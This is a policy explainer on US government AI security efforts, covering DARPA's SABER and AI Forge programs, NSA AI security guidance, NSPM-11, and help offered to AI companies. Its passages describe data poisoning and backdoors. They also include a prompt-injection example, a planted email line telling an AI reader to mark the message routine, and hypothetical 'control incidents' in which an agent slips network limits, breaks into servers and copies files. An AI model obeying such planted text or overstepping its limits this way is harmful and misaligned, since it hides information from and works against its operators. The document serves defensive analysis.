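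If the program has kept to its plan since February, the red team finished its third ground experiment around the end of November 2026 and will move on to the drone in March 2027. No results are public. Few may become public even when the program ends, because most of the work is classified Secret and DARPA reviews anything participants want to publish. This secrecy is reasonable because the results could reveal ways to defeat American vehicles, but it means outsiders cannot check whether the hypothesis held.

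DARPA told bidders that SABER assesses weaknesses and "is not interested in defense", although the red team will tell the vehicles' developers what it finds. The trade press and one contractor have nevertheless described the program as defensive, in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) and in Kitware's announcement, which mentions techniques to protect against attacks. SABER also excludes large language models and other generative AI. It tests small models that sort what a sensor detects into categories, such as road and obstacle. Bastian thinks industry already red-teams language models and neglects this older kind of model. SABER's findings will therefore help an Army unit with a self-driving truck far more than they help Anthropic or OpenAI.

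### AI Forge: research on frontier models

AI Forge is closer to those companies' concerns. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a program led by DARPA with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's university science. The plan named three subjects: interpretability, the study of why a model behaves as it does; control, the study of how to keep a model doing what its operators intend; and adversarial robustness, or resistance to deliberate attack.

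In January 2026 the organizers held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies, unnamed in the organizers' public documents, and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. The workshop produced a list of 15 research challenges, five in each subject. DARPA published the list in *AI Forge*, a guide for university teams, when it launched the program on June 1, 2026. In the launch announcement, also titled *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA promised to revisit the list every six months.

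DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no quick commercial return. This is convincing for some of the problems, such as AI that has to work across several levels of secrecy. It is less convincing for interpretability or data poisoning, which frontier AI companies study themselves, with more money. A better argument for AI Forge is that it offers computing time and models, along with grants, to university researchers who have good ideas but no access to the largest models. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, gave another reason. It shared the program manager's letter to universities and called the project a crucial step toward government and military use of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend.

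#### Finding the cause of a model's behavior

The first interpretability challenge is to distinguish the causes of a model's output from mere correlations. Suppose a model labels a truck in an aerial photograph as a missile launcher. A common kind of tool highlights the parts of the picture that mattered most, and here it highlights the truck's long shadow. This suggests that the shadow misled the model, but doesn't prove it. To test this, a researcher finds the pattern of activity inside the model that represents long shadows, suppresses it and runs the same photograph again. If the label changes to "truck", the shadow was at least part of the cause; otherwise, the highlighting was misleading.

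Researchers can already do experiments like this on selected behaviors. DARPA wants methods that also predict what the model will do under untested conditions, and that an operator can use without a team of specialists. The connection with security is strongest for backdoors, faults that an attacker plants in a model and that stay hidden until a particular trigger appears. Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger. A researcher who understood the model's mechanisms might find the backdoor without the trigger.

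This is still far off. According to the guide, "Interpretability methods do not currently scale." Automating them is also risky, because a program that writes explanations may produce fluent but wrong ones, and operators who get a plausible explanation may trust the model more than operators who get none.

#### Living with poisoned data

In its first robustness challenge, DARPA asks for models that behave acceptably even when some of their training data are bad, and for methods that provably limit what the bad data can do. DARPA considers it probably impossible to guarantee that the data are sound when models are trained on text from across the internet. An attacker may need only a small number of manipulated files, and that number need not grow with the size of the collection, so checking 99.9 percent of a trillion words could still leave enough bad ones for an attack.

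A known method illustrates such a limit. The owner divides the training files into 100 separate piles, trains one model on each, and has the 100 models vote on every answer. Each file is in only one pile, so an attacker who plants ten files can corrupt at most ten models. If 70 models vote that a piece of code is safe and 30 vote that it isn't, the attacker could have changed at most ten votes, too few to change the outcome. The owner can be sure of this without finding any of the poisoned files.

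The method does not suit frontier models well. Each of the 100 models learns from a hundredth of the data and is much weaker than one model trained on everything, and the owner has to run all of them for each answer. The method also works best when the answer is a simple choice, while a chatbot writes paragraphs that each model would word differently. DARPA's challenge is, in effect, to find a method with a similar guarantee that is practical for frontier models. As a fallback, DARPA asks for tests sensitive enough to reveal a backdoor's effects when nobody can find the data that caused it.

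The problem is worse for systems that keep learning after deployment, because the enemy can feed them misleading experience for months. In the guide, DARPA says the benefits of quick adaptation outweigh the risks of letting military systems learn in the field, which commits it to solving the security problem later.

#### Telling an attacker from a customer

Another challenge is defending against attackers who question a system repeatedly, learn from its answers and adjust. An attacker that is itself an AI system may send thousands of probes a second. DARPA considers fixed defenses insufficient against such attacks and asks for defenses that recognize suspicious patterns across many exchanges and respond proportionately, while keeping the system useful to everyone else.

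The guide doesn't mention distillation by name, but a company trying to stop a rival from copying its model through ordinary accounts has much the same problem. Each question the copier asks may be one that an honest customer would ask, so the company has to look for unusual patterns of questions, which some honest customers also produce. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to a copier. A detector that catches 90 percent of the copier's accounts and wrongly flags only 1 percent of honest ones will flag 900 accounts correctly and about 100,000 wrongly. The company can't close all the flagged accounts, but it can slow them down or ask for identification, which raises the copier's costs. DARPA's stated goal is similarly to make attacks more expensive rather than impossible.

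There is also no good way to tell whether a defense has worked. The last robustness challenge is to develop common measures and tests that an official could rely on before approving a system for use. Without them, a vendor may call its model robust only because it survived the attacks the vendor thought of.

The control challenges are about keeping AI systems within the limits their operators set and correcting them when they stray. None of the 15 challenges is about preventing the theft of a company's model weights, which is partly a matter of ordinary computer security.

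#### How universities get the money

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information released with the challenges, asked universities to describe their abilities by June 22. The agency planned several projects a year, each lasting up to a year and costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more. DARPA says it received nearly 130 replies.

Riverside Research, a nonprofit, runs the competition and signs the contracts. GovSignals, the company that operates the program's website, describes the process in *About AI Forge*. Each university may submit one five-page proposal on one challenge, however many AI professors it has. A governing council invites some of the teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day, then picks the winners, who have 12 months to produce something they can demonstrate to the council. In the first round, each project could receive up to $1.5 million, plus cloud computing.

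The project leaders must be American citizens or permanent residents, although other foreign researchers may take part with approval. The results should carry a permissive open-source license, which lets anyone use them. The list of government sponsors includes Cyber Command and the intelligence community as a whole, but doesn't name the NSA. Erwin Gianchandani of NSF said intelligence agencies would supply some of the practical problems.

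The first round has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. An undated count on the program's website showed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. A newer agenda, in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, reduces the 15 challenges to nine and adds a fourth subject, assurance, which covers how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. One of the nine is restoring secure operation after a successful attack, a sensible addition to a list that had mostly been about resisting attacks. According to the page, a schedule for the next round was due on October 23.

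Each project lasts 12 months, so work that starts around the end of 2026 will reach its demonstration around the end of 2027. Frontier AI companies release new models every few months, so a method that depends on the details of one model may be out of date before its inventors show it to the council. The program is most likely to succeed with methods that carry over from one generation of models to the next.

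### The AI Cyber Challenge: AI that repairs software

DARPA's best-known recent success in this area, the AI Cyber Challenge, used AI to secure ordinary software rather than securing AI itself. Teams in the challenge, which ran from 2023 to August 2025, built AI systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. The organizers tested these systems on widely used open-source programs in which they had planted flaws.

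In the final, the seven teams' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organizers hadn't planted, and supplied patches for 11. The average task cost about $152. Team Atlanta, led by researchers from Georgia Tech, won the first prize of $4 million, ahead of the security companies Trail of Bits and Theori.

Finding the 18 real flaws is a more persuasive result than finding the planted ones. A planted flaw reflects its author's idea of what a flaw looks like, and a system can become good at spotting that author's habits. The real flaws were in code that people use, and other programmers had overlooked them.

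All this work used AI to secure software, so it protects AI systems only indirectly. A frontier AI company's data center runs a great deal of open-source code. If one of the finalists' systems finds a flaw in the library that a server uses to open compressed files, and the maintainers fix it, a thief has one less way to reach the model's weights. But these systems repair flaws in code, so they would not fix a model that misreads a painted stop sign.

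DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source. It and its partner, the health research agency ARPA-H, set aside another $1.4 million for teams that got their technology into real critical software, apparently because the competition alone would not be enough to get the systems used.

### Getting research into use

Research often stalls after a successful demonstration, before it gets a budget. The military office that would buy a new tool plans its spending about two years ahead, must meet requirements that predate the tool, and wants a supplier who will still support it in ten years. A university team can't meet these needs, and its software may work well only when its inventors are present.

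DARPA's experience with formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, shows how long the military can take to adopt the agency's research. In a program that began in 2012, researchers used them to rebuild critical software on an unmanned helicopter. DARPA then gave professional hackers a foothold in part of the onboard computer, and they still couldn't reach the flight controls. Yet more than a decade after the program began, *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (Albon, 2025) reported that DARPA was still pressing the armed forces to adopt its tools for resilient software. Formal methods suit the code around an AI model better than the model itself, because nobody can specify exactly what a stop sign looks like, for example.

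Through Constellation, DARPA and Cyber Command are trying to shorten the delay between research and use for cyber tools. They began it in 2022 and made the arrangement binding in 2024 so that it would depend less on the goodwill of individual officials. Researchers usually finish their work and then look for a customer. Under Constellation, Cyber Command's operators help choose the research and try out early versions while the researchers are still under contract. The researchers deliver the software in installments and use the operators' complaints about one version to guide work on the next. Successful tools go into the shared platforms that the command uses for its operations.

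The history of Plan X, an older DARPA project, shows why the command wanted such an arrangement. DARPA started the project in 2012 to build software that displays a computer network as a map and helps commanders plan operations on it. Another Pentagon office later took it over and renamed it Project IKE, and it joined Cyber Command's program for command-and-control software only in 2021. That was a success by the standards of the field, but if an AI defense also took nine years, the models it was designed to protect would have been out of use for most of that time.

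SABER's results could follow the same route as other cyber tools, since DARPA lists Cyber Command among the program's intended transition partners. The others include the Army office that runs simulated threats for training and tests, and the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. The test and evaluation office would be the natural place for a permanent AI red team, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half in May 2025. Bastian also noted in the briefing that the Pentagon had no rules for certifying AI red teams and no range where they could practice combined physical and digital attacks. DARPA plans to deliver the toolkit in early 2028, but there may be no certified team to receive it by then.

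The ground vehicle in SABER's tests may be an example of technology leaving DARPA by a different route, through private investment. After the last RACER experiment, at the Army's training center at Fort Irwin in California, DARPA presented the technology as an opportunity for private equity, and several companies have grown out of the program. Private investors can move faster than a military budget, but they will fund what customers ask for, which for an off-road vehicle is speed and reliability long before resistance to an enemy's decoys.

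Constellation doesn't extend to frontier AI companies, and DARPA can't require them to adopt anything. Its best way to reach them is AI Forge's open-source license. Engineers at OpenAI or Google can download a university's new defense against poisoned data, test it and build it into their next model without signing a government contract, but so can engineers at Chinese AI companies.

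## How does the NSA secure the AI that the government itself uses?

Government agencies are already putting commercial AI models on classified systems, without waiting for DARPA's research. The NSA can make those models safer through the advice its specialists publish and through the binding rules for national security systems, which its director helps write as National Manager. Most of what the agency has published on AI security so far is advice.

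### The AI Security Center

The NSA created its AI Security Center after finding in a study that protecting AI models from theft and sabotage was a major national security challenge, according to SecurityWeek's *National Security Agency is Starting an Artificial Intelligence Security Center*. General Paul Nakasone, who then led both the NSA and Cyber Command, announced the center at the National Press Club in Washington on September 28, 2023. It brought together the agency's existing AI security work. Nakasone said that foreign adversaries had stolen American intellectual property for decades and would now try to "co-opt our advances in AI and corrupt our application of it", according to the Pentagon news service's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023).

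Nakasone told the center to develop recommended practices, ways to evaluate AI systems and frameworks for judging their risks. It was also to promote secure AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base. A standards office could do much of this, but it would lack the NSA's foreign intelligence. If intercepted messages show that a foreign hacking unit is looking for flaws in a particular program for running AI models, the center can urge agencies to update the program without revealing how it learned of the danger.

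The NSA put the center inside its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where its staff work with private companies and allied governments. Congress wrote this arrangement into law in December 2024. According to AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, the law required the director to establish the center inside the Collaboration Center within 90 days. The center had already existed for more than a year, so the practical effect was that the NSA could not abolish it for at least three years (Federal News Network, *Here are the key tech workforce provisions in the 2025 intel authorization*, 2024). The law gave the center two main tasks, which were to write guidance against tampering with AI systems and to promote secure use of AI on classified systems.

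Nakasone's successor, General Timothy Haugh, told a conference in 2024 that the center was most valuable for protecting intellectual property and for defending models "to ensure that they're being used properly" (Clark, *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology*). The center released a document under its original name on May 20, 2026, and became the Super Intelligence Security Center after the president's September order on terminology. Because the NSA's budget and staffing are secret, outsiders have to judge the center mainly by what it publishes.

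### The September 2026 reorganization

In early September 2026 General Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, told NSA staff that he was dividing the agency's work among five "mission centers", for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reported that he allowed 30 days to make the changes, and cited unnamed sources who said the aim was to get intelligence to the battlefield faster. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that implementation was expected to begin in October. A former official told Matishak that the centers should be fully working by January.

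Accounts differ on how much of the old structure will survive. Matishak reported that the five centers would replace the agency's directorates, the large divisions that now run its work. Otto (2026), in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*, wrote that the Washington Post had originally reported only that the NSA was creating five new organizations, each under a "mission director". The difference matters for AI security because the Collaboration Center is part of the Cybersecurity Directorate. That directorate had gone about a year without a permanent chief before the NSA appointed David Imbordino, according to The Record's *NSA selects new leads for key cybersecurity posts*.

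Matishak's sources did not know what would happen to the Collaboration Center, and the published accounts do not say where the security center inside it will go. One reason to put it in the new AI mission center is that the staff there will presumably know the models best. But if that center's director is mainly responsible for getting AI to analysts and commanders quickly, security specialists who want another month of testing will be unwelcome. The cybersecurity mission center would be a safer place for them, though further from the people who choose the models. Under the 2024 law, Rudd can move the whole Collaboration Center, but Congress would probably have to amend the law before he could take the security center out of it.

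The security center's web page still places it in the Collaboration Center. The NSA must have edited the page after the name change of September 29, when the 30 days were nearly over. But the editor seems to have done little more than replace one term with the other, since the page now credits the agency with "decades-long SI expertise". The page is therefore weak evidence that the center has not moved.

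The NSA's record with reorganizations is poor. About a decade ago, under a plan called NSA21, it tried to merge its offensive and defensive organizations, which many current and former officials consider a failure, Matishak reported. It began another plan around the start of Trump's second term but abandoned it. Officials said Rudd and his deputy, Tim Kosiba, expect the current overhaul to "break things" and plan to make corrections as they go. Nakasone called the overhaul "probably necessary" but said the result would depend on how the agency carried it out, Otto reported. Nakasone founded the security center and now sits on OpenAI's board, so he knows the work from both government and industry but also has a stake in it.

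### From advice to binding rules

The NSA usually publishes its advice as a nonbinding Cybersecurity Information Sheet, often signed by several agencies and allied governments. It can issue a sheet as soon as the signatories agree on the text.

Suppose a guidance sheet advises agencies to check a model's digital signature before loading the model. An agency's chief information officer can agree with this advice without acting on it. The advice becomes a lasting rule only if the Committee on National Security Systems adopts it. The NSA director can propose the rule and make the technical case for it, but he needs other committee members to agree. Agencies must then build the check into their national security systems. The official who approves each system for use should ask for evidence that the check works, or record why the system is running without it. The director can skip these steps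 by issuing an emergency order, but such orders are poorly suited to setting everyday standards because they respond to particular threats.

AI also makes rules harder to write. A rule that lists known attacks will soon be out of date, while one that requires only "adequate testing" lets an agency decide what is adequate. A sensible compromise is for the committee to require lasting measures, such as signature checks and access limits, and leave the changing list of attacks to the NSA's information sheets.

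### What the guidance recommends

#### Secure deployment, April 2024

The center's first unclassified guidance was *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the NSA published with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organizations that run someone else's model on their own computers or in a private cloud. It does not cover an agency that only uses a chatbot on a company's website.

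The agencies recommend treating a new model as if it might contain malicious code. Some file formats for model weights can contain programs that run when someone opens the file, so the buyer should inspect and scan the model in a separate, secure area before connecting it to anything important. The buyer should also ask the developer for a threat model, which describes the attacks the developer expects and the protections against them.

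The model should run inside a container or virtual machine, which limits what an attacker can reach after taking control of the model. Administrators should sign in with more than a password, and users should have access only to what their work requires. The agencies advise recording the model's inputs and outputs so that investigators can reconstruct an attack. They also advise repeating the full set of tests before putting a new version into use.

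To protect the weights, the owner should keep them in isolated storage or special security hardware, and the programs that answer users should return only the information the task needs, because extra detail helps an attacker. For example, if a model that sorts photographs returns "truck" with 71.3 percent confidence, an attacker can alter the picture slightly and see whether the figure falls. Without that figure, the attacker has to make many more attempts.

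The NSA mostly secures the government's AI by applying standard computer security to model files, so its measures protect against theft far better than against inputs designed to mislead a model. Examples of such inputs are a stop sign painted to fool an image recognition system and instructions hidden in an email.

#### Data security, May 2025

In *AI Data Security*, the NSA and its partners address the data that agencies use to train and operate models. They identify three risks: data suppliers, deliberate poisoning, and drift, which occurs when the world changes so much that the training data no longer resemble the data the model receives in use. An Army model trained on last year's enemy trucks may fail to recognize this year's, even without an attack. Drift usually degrades performance gradually, so a sudden drop is more likely to come from tampering or a broken sensor.

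The agencies recommend recording where each set of data came from and who has changed it. They also recommend encryption, access controls matched to the data's sensitivity, and secure deletion of data from old drives. Their main protection against tampering is the cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash. The supplier publishes the hash of the original file, and the agency that receives a copy computes the copy's hash. If the two match, the copy is almost certainly identical to the original. A digital signature on the hash shows who issued it.

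Hashes address a weakness in large collections of pictures from the web. The supplier often distributes a list of web addresses rather than the pictures, and each buyer downloads the pictures later. Some of the domains expire in the meantime, and an attacker can buy one and put a different picture at the old address. The new picture then enters the buyer's training data with the old picture's label. If the supplier included hashes, the buyer can detect the replacement and discard it.

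But websites also change pictures for innocent reasons, such as to shrink them, and the buyer will have to discard those too. A larger limitation is that a hash shows only that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash. If the attacker's text was already there when the supplier collected the data, the poisoned file will pass every later check. The agencies therefore also advise looking for abnormal data before training, which is much harder at the scale of a frontier model.

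#### Agents and incidents, 2026

The 2026 guidance reflects the spread of AI agents, which take actions such as running programs and sending messages. On April 30, the NSA joined an Australian-led group in issuing *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. On May 20, it issued its own document on security in the Model Context Protocol, a common method for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. The NSA's September advisory on distillation by Chinese companies concerns frontier AI companies more than government users.

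On October 20, the security center, CAISI, CISA and other agencies released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant real-world actions that its user did not intend (NSA, 2026). The agencies are concerned about agents that get around network restrictions, move sensitive data where it does not belong, or exploit flaws to break into other systems.

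One mistake can lead to all three, even when nobody attacks the organization and the agent is good at its task. For example, a testing team might ask an agent to find weaknesses in a dummy server, and the agent might discover a forgotten connection between the test network and the office network. It could then follow the connection, break into a real server and copy the files it finds back to the test machine, because it treats them as part of the exercise.

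The guidance contains ten practices to help organizations plan for such incidents, recognize them, decide which are urgent, contain them and report them. Recognizing them may be the hardest part, since an agent that uses an employee's password can look like the employee in the logs. Containing them also takes planning, because switching off the agent's computer may erase the record of what the agent did and leave copies of it running elsewhere.

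This guidance also covers a kind of failure that does not fit neatly into the president's definition of AI incident response in NSPM-11, which concerns "performance degradation or data loss or spillage". The agent in the example spilled data, but one that broke into the server without copying anything would have caused none of these problems. The guidance is only advice, though the NSA called it particularly important for people who protect national security systems.

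### What Congress and the president have ordered

Congress asked for a different kind of guidance, on theft and sabotage by foreign states, in section 6601 of the defense policy act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. The NSA director must identify weaknesses in advanced AI, especially those that ordinary computer security does not cover. The director must also identify which parts of the supply chain or development process would help a foreign state advance its own AI or compromise American systems. Congress also asked for strategies to protect AI technologies, detect attacks on them and recover afterward.

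The second of these tasks is the most useful and the most delicate. A company that knows which files would most help a rival can guard those files best, but spies could use the same list to choose what to steal. Congress therefore allowed the director to publish the guidance at classified or unclassified levels and to choose who receives it. The section also lets him work with companies and researchers who volunteer and provide them with computing resources, but it sets no deadline.

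President Trump set deadlines in NSPM-11, his memorandum of June 5, 2026. Three of its orders concern the security and governance of the government's own AI.

| Order | Who must carry it out | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A policy for governing AI in national security systems, section 3(c) | The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | September 3, 2026 |
| A joint strategy and baseline security practices, section 5(e) | The director of national intelligence, the secretary of war and the NSA director | October 3, 2026 |
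| Standard methods for testing AI systems, section 5(f) | The secretary of war, through the NSA director, and the director of national intelligence | October 3, 2026 |

The governance policy is the most likely to become binding, because the committee that makes the rules also has to write it. The White House asked for the policy to be as consistent as appropriate with the budget office's 2025 rules for civilian agencies. Those rules require agencies to test AI before using it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety, assess the likely effects, monitor the results and provide human oversight. They exempt national security systems, so the new policy could extend similar duties to those systems.

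The baseline practices are meant to set a common minimum for agencies. At present, one agency might isolate its model weights while another leaves a copy of the same model on a shared drive, and a thief would target the second agency. The test methods are meant to let agencies rely on one another's results, which they cannot do now. For example, the Army might try 50 known tricks on one AI assistant and find that 2 percent work, while an NSA red team adapts its attacks on another for a week and succeeds 40 percent of the time. Both results could be correct, but an official comparing them would learn almost nothing about which assistant is safer. The president also asked for ways to verify that systems meet requirements and to maintain high-security AI systems over time. A model that changes a month after approval may no longer meet the requirements.

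All three deadlines have passed, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the agencies met them. The president did not require anyone to announce when the work was finished. White House officials review the baseline practices and test methods before publication, and the test methods may be classified. The October guidance on incidents came out 17 days after the second deadline, but it is not a baseline for all agencies or a standard test.

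### Commercial models on top-secret networks

In May 2026 Politico reported that the NSA and Cyber Command had formed a joint task force to work out how to run commercial frontier models on the government's most secret networks. Rudd had emailed his staff about it earlier that month. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* and Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Plans to Adopt and Weaponize Latest Cyber-Capable AI Models* both summarize Politico's report. They give the same main facts but different numbers of unnamed sources.

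A Cyber Command officer leads the task force, and most of the technical expertise comes from the NSA's AI Security Center, according to The Decoder. The immediate reason for the effort was that AI models had begun to find software flaws faster than the best human hackers. In April, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos, which has this ability, to a restricted group of users. Anthropic estimated that others would have comparable tools within six to 24 months. A drawback of the task force's leadership is that the security center's specialists, who are likely to ask for more time, work under an officer from Cyber Command, which wants to use the models.

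#### How the NSA could get access

In August the NSA's deputy director, Kosiba, confirmed that the agency was talking with frontier AI companies about access to their models, but did not name the companies or say which models the NSA already used. Defense One (2026) noted that "access" could mean using a model through a service the company controls, installing a copy in a government environment, or using a model to test the security of classified networks.

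If the NSA uses an AI service on the company's own computers, the company keeps its model weights but can see the agency's questions, which may themselves be secret. Asking which of 12 phone numbers belongs to a general's driver, for example, reveals whom the NSA is watching. If the agency runs a copy on its own network, it keeps its questions private but has to guard the company's weights as well. It also needs enough advanced chips in its own secure facilities. In NSPM-11, the White House called for a plan to build high-security AI computing facilities, along with a test range where agencies could try out AI for national security work.

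#### Risks on a sealed network

Intelligence agencies have an unusual problem with prompt injection because much of what they read comes from their adversaries. Suppose a foreign officer suspects that the NSA intercepts his email. He could add a line telling any AI system that reads the message to mark it as routine. If the NSA's model follows that instruction, no analyst sees the message. Cutting the network off from the internet does not help, because the NSA's job is to collect such messages.

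Another risk is that a model might answer an innocent question with information from a file the user isn't allowed to open. People with security clearances may see only the secrets their work requires, but a model is most useful when it can search everything. The safest solution is to have the software check the user's permissions before it gives the model any files. Telling the model to keep secrets is much less reliable. Models can also memorize passages from their training data, so if the agency trained a model on the files, it would have to treat the new weights as no less secret than the most sensitive of those files, and it could not send them back to the company for repair.

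Models with strong hacking abilities create a risk of control incidents on classified networks. The agent that found a forgotten connection in the earlier example would do more harm on a network full of intelligence reports. An agency can reduce the risk by giving the agent few permissions and requiring a person to approve important actions, but this slows the agent down, and speed was part of its appeal.

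Depending on a supplier is also a risk. The White House ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A sealed network makes such interference difficult, but it also makes improvements harder to install, because someone has to carry each new version across and test it. The company's engineers also cannot easily examine a failure if they lack clearance to see the question that caused it.

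Cyber Command hopes to avoid dependence on one supplier by building infrastructure that can switch between models from any supplier. Its chief AI officer said the system should be ready even if operators want "an open-source made-in-China model", according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). A sealed network would stop such a model from sending secrets to China, but a hidden backdoor could still put weak code into a program that Cyber Command then used elsewhere. Switching will also take time if the agencies follow their own 2024 advice, which requires them to repeat the full set of tests for each model.

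#### What the government has decided

The task force has not published its findings, and the other public decisions do not show how much progress it has made. NSPM-11 gave agencies until October 3 to revise their purchasing procedures so they can quickly bring in advanced models from several suppliers.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, after a public dispute, which in theory barred the department from working with the company. Yet in June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA to help it use Mythos for intelligence, according to Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times: NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026). NSPM-11 allows waivers of up to a year for certain companies that agencies would otherwise have to drop, including for testing and urgent operational needs. A waiver could explain the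 arrangement, though no public document confirms that the NSA has one.

By September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October and had begun using military versions of other frontier models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The NSA is part of the Defense Department, but officials have not said publicly whether the move includes the agency's use of Mythos.

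## How can the NSA help private AI companies against foreign spies?

The NSA has power over AI on classified networks, but not over the original weights in a company's own data center. It can help there only if the company consents.

In section 4(c) of NSPM-11, President Trump gave the NSA director, the secretary of war, the secretary of energy and the director of national intelligence until October 3, 2026, to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships are meant to protect the most advanced American AI, including from malicious distillation, and the NSA director is to work through the agency's AI security center. The arrangement is voluntary, as the legal analysis *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (LexBlog, 2026) points out, so a company could accept the NSA's warnings but keep the agency's staff away from its servers. The officials have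 to coordinate their approaches to companies only "when practicable", so a company may hear from several of them about the same danger.

### The help on offer

The memorandum lists six kinds of help that a partnership may include. The kind most specific to the NSA is threat intelligence, the agency's knowledge of foreign hackers' plans, tools and targets.

In a joint red-team exercise, the NSA's specialists could imitate a particular foreign hacking unit. They might start with a junior employee's password and have two weeks to reach the model weights while the company's defenders try to detect them. The company's permission makes the break-in lawful, and the agreement can put customers' conversations off limits. Commercial red teams do similar work, but they know less about how a given foreign unit behaves once it is inside a network. The NSA may hold back its best knowledge, because using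 a secret technique in an exercise could expose it. The exercise also produces a written guide to the company's weak points, which somebody then has to protect. That could be hard even for an intelligence agency, since hackers got into an unclassified intelligence system belonging to the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in November 2026.

Help with vetting staff would address the risk of insiders recruited by foreign spies. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A private employer can check a candidate's degrees and criminal record but cannot search classified files for contacts with a foreign intelligence service. The government could do so with the employee's agreement.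 This is not mainly the NSA's job, since another Pentagon agency investigates most contractors who need security clearances. Vetting at the time of hiring also misses people who turn against their employer later. According to the indictment, the Google engineer began copying files about three years after he joined. Many of the best AI researchers were born abroad, so a company that treated foreign birth as a warning sign would lose talent and probably break the law against discrimination by national origin.

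The White House limits joint security research to work that companies "cannot undertake alone". One candidate is research on how hardware leaks data. A chip's power use and radio emissions vary slightly with the calculations it performs, and a spy with a sensor nearby may be able to reconstruct some of the data. The NSA has studied such emissions from government equipment for decades, but much of what it knows is classified. A joint project could test the chips that run frontier models without publishing how to carry out the attack.

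Data centers need fences and guards as well as network security. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that they have recently become more attractive targets in times of geopolitical tension. The NSA can advise on tampered equipment and on the remote controls for cooling and power. The Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's largest computers, knows more about guarding a site than the NSA does.

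### What the NSA already does for defense suppliers

The last item on the White House's list is technical support like that given to the defense industrial base. The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center offers this support free to companies that have a Pentagon contract or access to nonpublic Pentagon information.

One of the NSA's services blocks connections to known malicious websites. When an employee clicks a link, the computer looks up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System, the internet's address book. A company that enrolls sends these lookups through a protected version of the system. If the site is on a list of malicious sites, which can include ones the NSA has learned of through intelligence, the lookup fails and the computer never connects. This can also cut off malicious software already inside the company when it tries to contact its operator.

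Another service examines the company from outside, as an attacker would. The NSA's contractors scan the company's internet-facing machines for problems such as outdated software or a forgotten login page, then send it a list of repairs in order of urgency. The agency has also tried automated penetration testing, in which software attempts to break in and records how far it gets. Companies can also exchange threat information with NSA analysts.

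The defense industrial base has more than 200,000 companies, and only a small share have enrolled in the NSA's free service. Someone at each company still has to sign up, read the results and fix the problems, and many of these companies are machine shops with no security staff.

A frontier AI company already employs a large security team that filters addresses and scans its own machines, and the NSA's filter would do little against distillation by paying customers. The most useful help the NSA can offer such a company is the exchange of intelligence. Some companies may already qualify for the NSA's help, since the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. Section 4(c) therefore matters most for companies without defense work and for Anthropic, whose standing with the Pentagon has been in dispute.

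### From an intercepted message to a warning

Suppose the NSA is reading the messages of a foreign hacking unit. One operator sends another a list of 40 user names and the address of a login page, and says "the client" wants the files by the end of the month. The agency collected the messages abroad, under its foreign intelligence authority, without accessing an American company's network.

An analyst then has to work out who the unit is targeting. The login page may belong to a cloud provider that serves thousands of businesses, and the operators may use a code name for the target. If the user names match engineers at an AI company in San Francisco, that company is a likely victim. NSA reports normally replace the names of Americans and American companies with a phrase such as "a U.S. company", but the rules allow the agency to reveal the name of a person or company that a foreign intelligence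 service is targeting.

The original report is too secret to send to the company because it shows which messages the NSA can read, and the unit would change its methods if it found out. The agency therefore writes a version without sources and methods, which might contain only three internet addresses, the list of user names and advice to check sign-ins since May 3. The company doesn't learn who the attackers are, how the government knows or how certain it is. A more specific warning would be more useful but more likely to give away its source. Even blocking the three addresses may alert the operators if the company does it an hour after they first discussed them.

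The NSA can deliver the warning directly to a partner, as can the FBI, which often notifies victims of hacking. Company employees with security clearances and access to a secure room can receive more detail. They may not share the classified parts with colleagues who lack clearances, who may include the engineers who run the affected servers. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes cleared AI specialists working inside the NSA and suggests that NSPM-11 extends the arrangement. Such specialists could tell the agency which warnings their employers would find useful, but the same secrecy rules would bind them.

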